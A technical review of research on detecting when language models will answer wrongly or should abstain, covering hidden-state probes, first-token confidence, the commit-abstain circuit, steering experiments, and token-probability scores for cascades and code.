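On TriviaQA, seeing the answer seems to help more. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 for Llama 3.3 70B, using probes trained on the question alone. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports more than 0.96 for versions of the same two models, using probes on the tokens of the answer. Part of the gap comes from the second paper's stronger method, because its best probes also adjusted some of the model's weights. *No Answer Needed* only subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right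 ones and measured how far each new question lay in that direction.

### Topic, difficulty or the model's own knowledge

A probe can predict errors without using information about what the model knows, because some questions are hard for every model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. For factual questions, the frequency of the question's wording in the training data is also a weak predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.6 according to *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025).

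In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue that cues of this kind explain much of the reported success of probes. Some cues come from faulty datasets. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a probe can learn that answers about people's fields are often marked wrong. Other cues come from the form of the question. On the Mintaka dataset, Llama-3-8B answered 73 per cent of yes/no questions correctly but only 40 per cent of questions with a numerical answer. A probe that recognises yes/no questions will score well on this dataset even if it has learned nothing about Llama.

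To measure the total effect, Seo and colleagues gave each question to a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. The encoder has no access to Llama's hidden states and is too small to store many facts, so the classifier has to rely on the question. They trained a second classifier on Llama's hidden states and compared the two. They repeated the comparison on harder versions of the datasets, which left out easily guessed types of question or had test questions on topics absent from training.

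| Dataset | Question text only | Llama's hidden state | Difference | First-token confidence, one-word prompt |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no questions, new topics | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
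| Explain, original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.62 |

On the original ParaRel, the question text alone gives an AUROC of 0.83, so the hidden state's 0.89 is an improvement of only 0.06. On the harder versions, the hidden state scores lower, between 0.69 and 0.73, but still beats the question text by 0.07 to 0.18.

The subtraction only roughly measures what the hidden state contributes. If the question text alone gives a score of 0.83, even a perfect probe can add at most 0.17. Llama may also recognise obscure subjects and difficult wording better than a tiny encoder does, in which case some of the remaining difference still comes from the question.

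Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the same objection by changing the dataset. They trained a hidden-state probe on TriviaQA and compared it with a classifier that received only an OpenAI text embedding of the question. On average over six models, the embedding classifier did slightly better on other TriviaQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.78. On questions about which country a city is in, it fell to 0.68 while the probe reached 0.84. The probe also did better on birth years (0.75 against 0.66) and Olympic medals (0.66 against 0.61). These results are hard to explain if the hidden state provided only the topic. About 160 labelled questions were enough to train a robust probe, so it had little opportunity to memorise quirks of the dataset.

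The transfer did not extend to the word problems in GSM8K, where neither method was much better than chance. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained separate probes on 16 datasets and found that most of the probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the hidden state. A probe trained on one dataset was often close to chance on another, although probes did transfer among maths datasets and among factual ones. They measured accuracy against a baseline of 0.5, which is fair only if right and wrong answers are equally common. In both studies, no single "I know" signal covered every task, so operators should train a probe on questions like those it will face.

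Cohen and colleagues found that larger models were no better, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got their most consistent results from their largest model. The second finding is based on a single 70-billion-parameter model.

A system that abstains can legitimately use question-side cues. Chow's rule requires the probability that the answer is correct, however that probability is estimated. If a model is weak on history, the system should decline more history questions. But when users ask about new topics, what the probe learned about the old ones may no longer apply.

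Seo and colleagues' results also suggest a more robust signal. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities at the first answer token. This score did worse than the hidden-state probe on all four original datasets but better on three of the four harder versions. Their explanation is that a single number can hold little information about the topic, so a classifier can't learn topic-based shortcuts from it. The exception was Explain, which asks for descriptions, and these are hard to compress into one word.

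### Confidence at the first answer token

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether one number of this kind could replace repeated sampling. They take the 100 most probable tokens at the first answer position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy H. First-token confidence is then

φ = 1 − H / log 100.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.90 and two others have 0.05 each. With natural logarithms, H is 0.39 and log 100 is 4.61, so φ is 0.91. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.10 each, H is 2.30 and φ is 0.50. φ is 0 only if all 100 tokens are equally probable. Two tokens with a probability of 0.50 each still give a φ of 0.85, so φ is not a probability of being correct, and an operator has to calibrate it before comparing it with Chow's threshold.

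Gabriel and Wang tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. For comparison, they sampled ten more answers to every question and measured semantic agreement, the share of samples with the same meaning as the greedy answer. If that answer was George Eliot in the *Middlemarch* example, semantic agreement would be 1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The mean AUROCs over the three models were:

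| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|--|--|--|--|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement, ten samples | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Same wording, ten samples | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had a higher AUROC than semantic agreement in all six combinations of model and dataset. Gabriel and Wang used a paired bootstrap to test whether these gaps could be due to chance. They resampled the 1,000 questions with replacement 1,000 times, recomputing both AUROCs each time, and counted a gap as significant if semantic agreement did at least as well in fewer than 5 per cent of the resamples. Three of the six gaps were significant, so they write that their score "matches" semantic agreement and don't claim that it is generally better. Only two would be significant under a strict correction for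 running six tests.

The mean advantage also falls from 0.026 to 0.018 without Mistral on PopQA, which had by far the largest gap, 0.067. Semantic agreement over ten samples can take only eleven values, so it leaves many ties that a continuous score can break, which may account for part of the advantage.

Even if the two scores performed equally well, the first token would be more practical to use, because semantic agreement requires eleven answers instead of one, plus a second model to compare them. A system that abstains on low first-token confidence doesn't have to finish the one answer. When Gabriel and Wang combined the two scores, the extra samples raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, with the largest gain, 0.045, for Mistral on TriviaQA.

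The method requires finding the first answer token. Gabriel and Wang skip spaces, punctuation and template text such as "Answer:", which works when the model replies with a bare name but fails when it begins by restating the question. Seo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B began 84.5 per cent of its descriptions with part of the subject's name under an ordinary prompt, and 12.1 per cent when told to answer in one word. (Their table swaps these columns, but their text and examples support this reading.) Copying a name from the question is easy, so the model does it with high probability whether or not it can say anything true about the subject.

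The score also treats different spellings as different answers. Merging the three correct openings in the Saint Basil's example would raise φ by 0.11. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it compares finished answers.

Neither score catches confident errors. If a model asked for the capital of Australia puts a probability of 0.97 on "Sydney" and the rest on "Canberra", φ is 0.97. Nearly all of ten sampled answers would also be "Sydney", so semantic agreement would be just as misleading. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge this limit and recommend retrieval, outside verification or human review where such errors would be dangerous. Their evidence also covers only short factual answers in English from fairly small models.

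### The prompt alone, or a short prefix

For longer answers, a score might need more than the first token but less than the full text. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) propose Logit Magnitude, a score that uses raw logits instead of probabilities. It depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them, so it can capture information that entropy misses. At each step, they combine the largest positive logits and treat a higher total as a sign of greater uncertainty. The answer's score is the average over the M most uncertain tokens, and generation stops once a set number of consecutive new tokens have not entered that group.

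With Qwen3.5-4B, stopping early lowered the AUROC only from 0.793 to 0.791 on CoQA and from 0.751 to 0.750 on NewsQA. But across two small models and three datasets, the method still used about 75 to 88 per cent of the tokens in the full answer. When the researchers instead cut answers off at fixed fractions, relatively short prefixes were enough on CoQA and NewsQA. On emrQA, which contains questions about medical records, the AUROC rose more gradually as the prefixes got longer.

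They also built MetaUE, which needs no generated tokens. A separate encoder processes the prompt, and a small network predicts the Logit Magnitude that the main model would have produced. For Qwen3.5-4B on NewsQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.717, not far below the 0.750 from a partial answer. The encoder never receives the main model's hidden states, so MetaUE depends on the same kind of question-side information that Seo and colleagues tried to isolate, and its result is not evidence that the main model's own state indicates a coming error. MetaUE could still help an operator reject doubtful prompts before running a large model.

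Logit Magnitude failed for Llama 3 on emrQA, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated logits. They haven't established when this happens, so an operator would need to check the score on each new model.

### Missing knowledge or failed recall

Low confidence at the first token may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but fails to retrieve it. Sok and colleagues tried to tell these apart with First-Token Cueing. They started the response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue greedily. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, so the cue was never the whole answer. Across 16 models, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. Random first tokens lowered accuracy, so starting the answer for the model doesn't help by itself.

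The original first-step probabilities helped predict which errors the cue would correct. The cue corrected about two thirds of the errors in which the right token had ranked second to fifth, and fewer than a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand. In about two fifths of the errors by Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, the model had given a correct opening a reasonable probability but generated a different one.

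A cue also reveals information about the answer. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with its own cue and with its partner's. They used questions for which the correct opening was outside the model's main candidates, and compared openings to which the model had assigned about equal probability. If the cue worked only as a hint, the model should continue from either opening with equal confidence. In four models, it continued more confidently from the correct opening in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that the models had stored something about many of the answers, though the preference is far from reliable on any single question.

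Results from written-out reasoning support the same conclusion. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question in 16 sampled attempts, it reached the correct answer at least once for 77 per cent of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. A model can also recall the relevant facts and still fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models decided which of two scientists fitted a description, then answered separate questions about the facts that settled the choice. In 61 per cent of its errors, the configuration labelled Claude-low answered both separate questions correctly.

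If a system can only answer or abstain, it doesn't matter whether the model lacks the fact or fails to recall it, because a wrong answer is equally wrong either way. The difference matters if the system can also look the fact up or reason at length, since a failure of recall may be worth a second attempt. Trying other openings is unlikely to be enough. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 different first characters and keep the continuation it was most confident in. At least one continuation was correct for two thirds of the questions, but the method helped little because the model was usually more confident in the continuation of its own wrong opening than in the correct one.

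## Why models answer when their own state points to abstaining

A probe can often detect from the prompt alone that a question has no answer, yet the model that processed the prompt still answers it. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment. They look for its cause in the forward pass that produces the first output token, before any generated text can influence the choice.

### The commit-abstain margin

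With A for the set of abstaining tokens, C for all other tokens and z(v) for the logit of token v, the commit-abstain margin for a prompt x is

Δ(x) = max z(v) for v in C − max z(v) for v in A.

Suppose the highest logits are 15.0 for "The", 14.6 for "Unfortunately", 14.5 for "I" and 12.0 for "Yes", and "Unfortunately" and "I" belong to A. The margin is 15.0 − 14.6 = 0.4, so under greedy decoding the model starts to answer. But the two abstaining tokens together hold 55 per cent of the probability among these four, so if the model sampled at temperature 1, it would start to abstain more often than not. The study used greedy decoding throughout, so its results may not carry over to sampled output when the margin is small.

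To choose the abstaining tokens, the researchers ran ten models on 1,000 unanswerable questions held out from the main experiment. They collected the first token of each response that matched a standard phrase for not knowing. Two annotators then read each token and the ten after it, and judged whether it opened an abstention or an answer. They agreed 98.3 per cent of the time. The final set has 17 tokens, including "I", "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unclear".

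A test based on single words can mistake an answer for an abstention, as when "I" opens "I believe it was Darwin", or miss an abstention, as when "The" opens "The passage doesn't mention this". The researchers tried larger sets that included words like "The" whenever the next ten tokens confirmed an abstention, and their main results hardly changed.

Under greedy decoding, the sign of the margin only shows which set the first token belongs to, so the 97.6 per cent agreement with the full response measures how well the first token predicts the rest. Most exceptions began as answers and then switched to abstaining. The agreement doesn't prove that the model had decided whether to abstain before it wrote the token, because a response that opens with "Unfortunately" would probably end in abstention even if the word had been chosen at random. To test this, an experimenter would have to force the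 opposite opening and see whether the model returned to its original choice.

### Errors in both directions

The ten models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Each received 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, half of them answerable. Averaged over the models, the results at a threshold of zero were:

| Dataset | Why a question has no answer | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
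|--|--|--|--|--|
| KUQ | nobody knows | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | the passage doesn't contain it | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | a needed document is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| Mean | | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

The AUROC for predicting answerability from the first-step logits was above chance for every model on every dataset, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. The logits therefore contain information about answerability, but the models still decide poorly when to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues concentrate on unanswerable questions that models answer, but models abstain on answerable questions just as commonly.

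On MuSiQue, much of the error comes from where the threshold is set. Llama 3.1 8B declined 74 per cent of the answerable questions and answered only 1.6 per cent of the unanswerable ones, although its margin ranked the two kinds well, with an AUROC of 0.875. A threshold below zero would have recovered many good answers and added a few bad ones. On KUQ and SQuAD 2.0, both kinds of error are frequent, so moving the threshold mostly reduces one by increasing the other.

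### Finding the components responsible

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token's hidden state separately. Every head and sublayer adds its output to a running total, and the final hidden state is that total. If we hold the model's last rescaling step fixed, the logits are linear in the final state, so the margin is also a sum:

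Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ vₖ(x),

where vₖ(x) is the contribution of component k and κ(x) collects the remaining constant terms. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining.

In one example, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ classes this as an open research problem with no established answer. The model answered yes, with a margin of +7.94. The MLP sublayer in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. Sublayers in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73, too little to reverse the choice.

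A large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters, since later components may compensate for its loss. The researchers therefore used a method called causal gating, which tests many components together:

1. They rank all components by how much their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, and keep between 72 and 87 candidates per model.
2. They give each candidate a gate that scales its output between 0 and 1. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
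3. From that starting point they train the gates twice more, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate.
4. A component whose gate stays open despite the closing pressure counts as commitment-promoting. One whose gate stays closed despite the opening pressure counts as abstention-promoting. Components that follow the pressure both times count as irrelevant.

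The researchers repeated this from ten random starting points and kept only components that received the same role at least eight times. They call these components the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which makes up 2.0 to 11.8 per cent of all components (median 5.2 per cent). The initial ranking limits how large the circuit can be, but in three models they checked, quadrupling the number of candidates changed neither count by more than two. The circuit's contributions alone give the right sign of the margin in 88.4 per cent of cases.

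The names of the two roles are a little misleading. Suppose a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes the model toward answering in both cases. The method still classes it as abstention-promoting, because closing its gate helps the model separate the two kinds of question.

### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues found that commitment-promoting components tend to be in earlier layers of the single pass that precedes the first token. The contributions add up in favour of answering through the first 80 per cent of the layers, both when the model wrongly answers and when it rightly abstains. The total then drops sharply when the model abstains, but when it wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90 per cent of the depth and then drops too little to make the model abstain.

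They infer that models answer because the correction arrives late and is too weak. The lateness is clearer in some models than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average abstention-promoting component is deeper than the average commitment-promoting one by 14 per cent of the network's depth. In Gemma 3 4B the gap is only 2 per cent, yet that model answered the largest share of unanswerable questions, 41 per cent.

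The researchers also removed components directly. Removing all the abstention-promoting ones changed 17.1 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8 per cent the other way, but lowered the AUROC by only 0.03. These components thus affect the model's threshold for answering more than how it ranks questions. Less intuitively, removing the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more often, with 31.7 per cent of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and 3.4 per cent changing the other way. The AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. The commitment-promoting components evidently also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so the two groups do not simply have opposite effects.

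Amplification fits that picture better. Tripling the output of the components gave these error rates on held-out questions:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|--|--|--|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The two error rates add up to about 62 in every row. Amplification changes how often a model answers but barely changes overall accuracy, much as a different threshold would.

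Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by a factor of 100 or more nearly eliminated wrongful abstention, but amplifying the abstention-promoting components by that much never eliminated wrongful answers. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstaining signal is intrinsically weaker. However, a component amplified that strongly dominates the hidden state, so the result is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily operates.

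### A better decision from the same pass

If the margin is a sum, it loses any information in the separate terms. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on those terms, which are the contributions of the circuit's components (16 to 64 per model), along with a few summary statistics. The network estimates the probability that the question is answerable, and the system abstains when this estimate falls below a threshold set on held-out training questions. The network needs only the pass over the prompt that the model makes anyway.

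Average accuracy in choosing whether to answer or abstain rose 12.2 points, from 69.2 to 81.4 per cent, and AUROC from 0.782 to 0.864. A plain logistic regression on the same inputs gained 10.6 points, so most of the benefit comes from the inputs. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4 per cent.

Wrongful abstention fell from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent of answerable questions. The improvement on unanswerable questions was much smaller. Half of the test questions were answerable, so the published accuracy and recall figures imply these error rates:

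| Dataset | Unanswerable questions answered, before / after | Answerable questions declined, before / after |
|--|--|--|
| KUQ | 35% / 8% | 24% / 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% / 39% | 25% / 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% / 26% | 47% / 19% |
| Mean | 30% / 25% | 32% / 13% |

On MuSiQue, the classifier more than doubled the number of unanswerable questions the system answered. It prevented 28 wrongful abstentions per hundred answerable questions but added 14 wrongful answers per hundred unanswerable ones. If a correct answer earns one point, this trade is worthwhile only when a wrong answer loses less than about two points, even assuming that every answer the classifier released to an answerable question was correct. An operator who penalizes wrong answers more heavily would have to raise the classifier's threshold.

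Part of the gain may also come from the classifier's fitted threshold, since the researchers compared the classifier with a margin cut off at zero. For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, the zero cutoff gave an accuracy of 60.2 per cent and the classifier 78.6 per cent. If the margins of the two kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.875 corresponds to an accuracy of about 79 per cent at the best threshold, so a better cutoff for the margin might have done as well as the classifier. On KUQ, the same rough calculation gives 71 per cent for the average model, far below the classifier's 92 per cent, so the separate components do seem to add information there.

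Some of that information may concern KUQ's typical wording, as with other probes that use only the prompt. When the researchers applied the trained classifier without changes to SelfAware, which also includes questions without a definite answer, its accuracy was 76 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the margin. On both SelfAware and a second unfamiliar dataset, it beat the margin for all ten models and for two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, by an average of 6.9 points. Some of what the classifier learned therefore applies beyond KUQ, though less than the KUQ result suggests.

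The circuit classifier was more accurate than HaMI, a detector that reads the hidden states of a response of up to 64 tokens, in 20 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. Its average accuracy was 81.4 per cent, against 79.2 for HaMI. For questions that have no answer, a system can therefore decide slightly better on average at the first step than after generating text. It is less clear that this requires finding a circuit, because the baselines include linear probes that estimate the model's error, but no ordinary probe trained on the full hidden state at the last prompt token to recognise unanswerable questions.

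It is also hard to decide what counts as a wrong choice. In one SQuAD 2.0 example, a passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question is whose key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B wrote that Labour's key figures did not return. A reader might well prefer this correction to "I don't know", but the study counts it as an unsupported answer because it doesn't open with an abstaining phrase.

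### When the question has an answer

Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, but Google DeepMind researchers studied them in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions, each with four options that included a correct answer. The models had to reply with a single digit, so they chose an answer or abstained at the first answer token.

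In the first of the experiment's four phases, models had to pick an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, calibrated on other questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7 per cent right. In the second phase, models could also abstain by choosing a fifth option. GPT-4o then answered 30.0 per cent correctly and 13.4 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 56.6 per cent.

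GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline in the second far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, with a standardised effect about ten times as large as any of theirs. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77 per cent, with a gradual transition around that point.

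This is evidence that abstention follows confidence, but the resulting decisions were poor. Compared with the first phase, GPT-4o gave up 337 correct answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, and its selective accuracy rose only to 69.1 per cent. Its own point of indifference implies that answering is worthwhile only above 77 per cent accuracy, so by that standard it would have done better to decline every question. On the calibration questions, the same confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90. If it ranked the test questions equally well and the scores followed bell curves, a strict cutoff at the same coverage would have given a selective accuracy above 90 per cent. The prompt may have contributed to the poor decisions, since it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

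In the third phase, the researchers used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its hidden states over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, all answered correctly, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this vector to the hidden state on other questions, or subtracted it. The abstention rate was 28.2 per cent without steering, 66.5 per cent with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

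The researchers attribute 67 per cent of this effect to a shift of probability from the abstaining option to the answers, and 26 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The first figure is less informative than it seems, because a model abstains when the abstaining option is more probable than every answer, so measuring the shift is close to measuring the outcome itself. The researchers also selected the 50 questions by the gap in probability between the best answer and abstaining, which is nearly the commit-abstain margin. The steering shows that moving the hidden state along a particular direction changes this gap, and that changing the gap changes the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents the chance of being right.

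The accuracy results support the same conclusion. Steering raised coverage from 33.5 to 93 per cent, while selective accuracy fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. The questions that Gemma declined under low-confidence steering were not much harder for it than the ones it answered. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 of the output probabilities. In this case the model had no better signal that it was failing to use, so a classifier like the one for unanswerable questions would have had little information to draw on.

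In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it abstained too often. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46 per cent. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested with stated penalties answered too often instead. The effect of such instructions also depends heavily on their wording. Gemma rarely abstained under the original prompt, so the researchers tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80 per cent of questions at a threshold of 100 per cent, and the researchers used the paraphrase with the highest rate. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions in the second phase, so the results describe models that abstained more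 readily.

### Known names and declining by default

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced a more specific signal for questions about people, films or places. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they searched for directions that were active at the last token of a name for only one of the two groups.

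The directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar names were in the middle layers and worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. One was active on the real film title *12 Angry Men* and another on the invented *20 Angry Men*. The model's internal state therefore reflects whether a name is familiar while the model is still processing the question.

Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly every question in a test set, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The added directions were about twice the size of the hidden state, compared with at most 6 per cent in the Gemma 3 interventions. Random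 directions of the same strength served as a control.

The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts from the tokens of a name, and they attend less to names that the model doesn't recognise. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to familiar names. A false signal of unfamiliarity could therefore both make the model decline and prevent it from retrieving a stored fact.

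A language model can recognise a name without having the information to answer a question about it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this can lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to make up an answer. The model declines by default because a circuit that makes it say it has too little information is active for any question. Features for known entities suppress this circuit for the basketball player Michael Jordan but not for the unknown name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same thing can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

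Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal closer to the answer, in the hidden state of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model after the end of the question. They used questions that the model had answered instead of declining. A direction associated with undisclosed or uncertain information separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which is better than chance but leaves many confident errors undetected.

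The default that Anthropic found seems to conflict with the pattern in the Commit-Abstain Circuit, where support for answering builds up first and abstention has to overcome it. The two findings come from different models, methods and questions. Anthropic examined a few prompts about named people and notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over thousands of questions, many of them about passages in the prompt, where a familiar name doesn't indicate that the passage contains the answer. To correct first-step decisions, a developer would have to measure which error a given model makes on each kind of question. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, already declines 74 per cent of answerable questions on MuSiQue, and strengthening abstention would only increase that share.

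## How confidence changes after the first answer token

The model produces new scores with each token after the first answer token. Several studies report that the signal of an error degrades as the answer continues, which can mean three different things. A high token probability may no longer indicate a right answer. The model may become less likely to say that it doesn't know once it has started to answer. Or the hidden state may lose information, so that a probe predicts correctness less accurately from a late token than from an early one.

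As a model generates an answer, its token probabilities, the error information in its hidden states, and its tendency to support what it has already written can change independently. A model can assign its next token a probability near 1 while a probe on the same hidden state still detects an error, and it can generate support for a claim that it would reject if asked about it separately. There is strong evidence that token probabilities become less informative about correctness as the answer continues, whereas later hidden states are mostly slightly more informative than earlier ones.

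### Why later tokens look certain

The probability of a token depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives a wrong name in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.98 and 0.99. The first probability is low because several names are still possible. After the first token, only one familiar name fits, so the next two tokens are easy to predict. Their probabilities are high even though the chance that the answer is right has already dropped to almost nothing, because they measure only how well the model can complete the name.

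A system that decides whether to release the answer has to combine these probabilities into one score. It usually takes their logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. The logarithms here are −1.20, −0.02 and −0.01. Their sum is −1.23, which corresponds to a probability of 0.29 for the whole name. Their average is −0.41, or 0.66 per token, and their minimum is −1.20, from the first token. The sum and the minimum reflect the first token's low probability, but the average hides much of it. If the name had three more tokens at 0.99 each, the average would rise to 0.81 per token, even though the answer would still be wrong.

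A good score would put this wrong name below right answers, but each of the three sometimes fails:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Wrong name | 0.30, 0.98, 0.99 | −1.23 | −0.41 | −1.20 |
| Right name, one token | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Right sentence, twelve tokens | 0.90 each | −1.26 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Right answer after an arbitrary opening word | 0.25, 0.97, 0.97 | −1.45 | −0.48 | −1.39 |

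The average ranks the wrong name above the one-token answer, and the sum ranks it above the twelve-token sentence. The minimum correctly ranks it below both. But all three scores rank the last answer too low because they penalize its one improbable token, which was only a harmless choice between opening words.

If a system records the probabilities of early tokens, it can still use them as evidence of uncertainty after generating later ones. High probabilities on later tokens can hide that uncertainty if the system uses only the latest token's probability or averages across all tokens.

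### Length bias

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores as rules for deciding which inputs a smaller FLAN-T5 model (2022) should pass to a larger one. In French-to-English translation, the sum passed on too many inputs with long outputs, because every additional token lowers it. The average passed on too many inputs with short outputs, because token probabilities tended to rise over the course of an output, which gave long outputs more high-probability tokens to raise their average. Length was still somewhat informative, because the longest translations often kept repeating the same phrase.

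The researchers also tried quantiles. They sorted an output's token log-probabilities from lowest to highest and took the value at a fixed fraction of the way up. A fraction of 0 gives the minimum, and 0.8 gives one of the more confident tokens. Finally, they trained a small model to combine many quantiles with the sum and the average. They measured the output quality of the cascade, averaged over all shares of inputs passed on. The changes relative to passing on inputs at random were:

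| Task | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.8 quantile | Trained combination |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| TriviaQA | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| MNLI (classifying sentence pairs) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| TyDiQA, Swahili questions | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

No fixed score was best everywhere. The sum and the minimum did poorly on TriviaQA, but this doesn't prove that they failed to detect errors. A cascade benefits only if the larger model correctly answers questions that the smaller one gets wrong, and average accuracy on TriviaQA was at most 10 per cent under every rule. A system that abstains doesn't need a better model to take over, so the scores could rank differently for abstention.

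Averaging works especially poorly for computer code, because one wrong operator can break an otherwise correct program. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) therefore averages only the five highest token entropies. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on programming tasks in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, the mean entropy over all tokens predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.65 for the single highest entropy and 0.66 for the mean of the five highest. On Python tasks with Qwen3-14B, the five-token score matched the best baseline that compares several generated programs and took less than a third of the time.

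The choice of tokens to include in the score also matters. For Qwen3-14B, the five highest entropies among the code tokens gave an AUROC of 0.716, while those among the comments gave 0.375. A value below 0.5 means that uncertain comments were more common in correct programs. But including both gave 0.728, so ignoring the comments would have made the result slightly worse.

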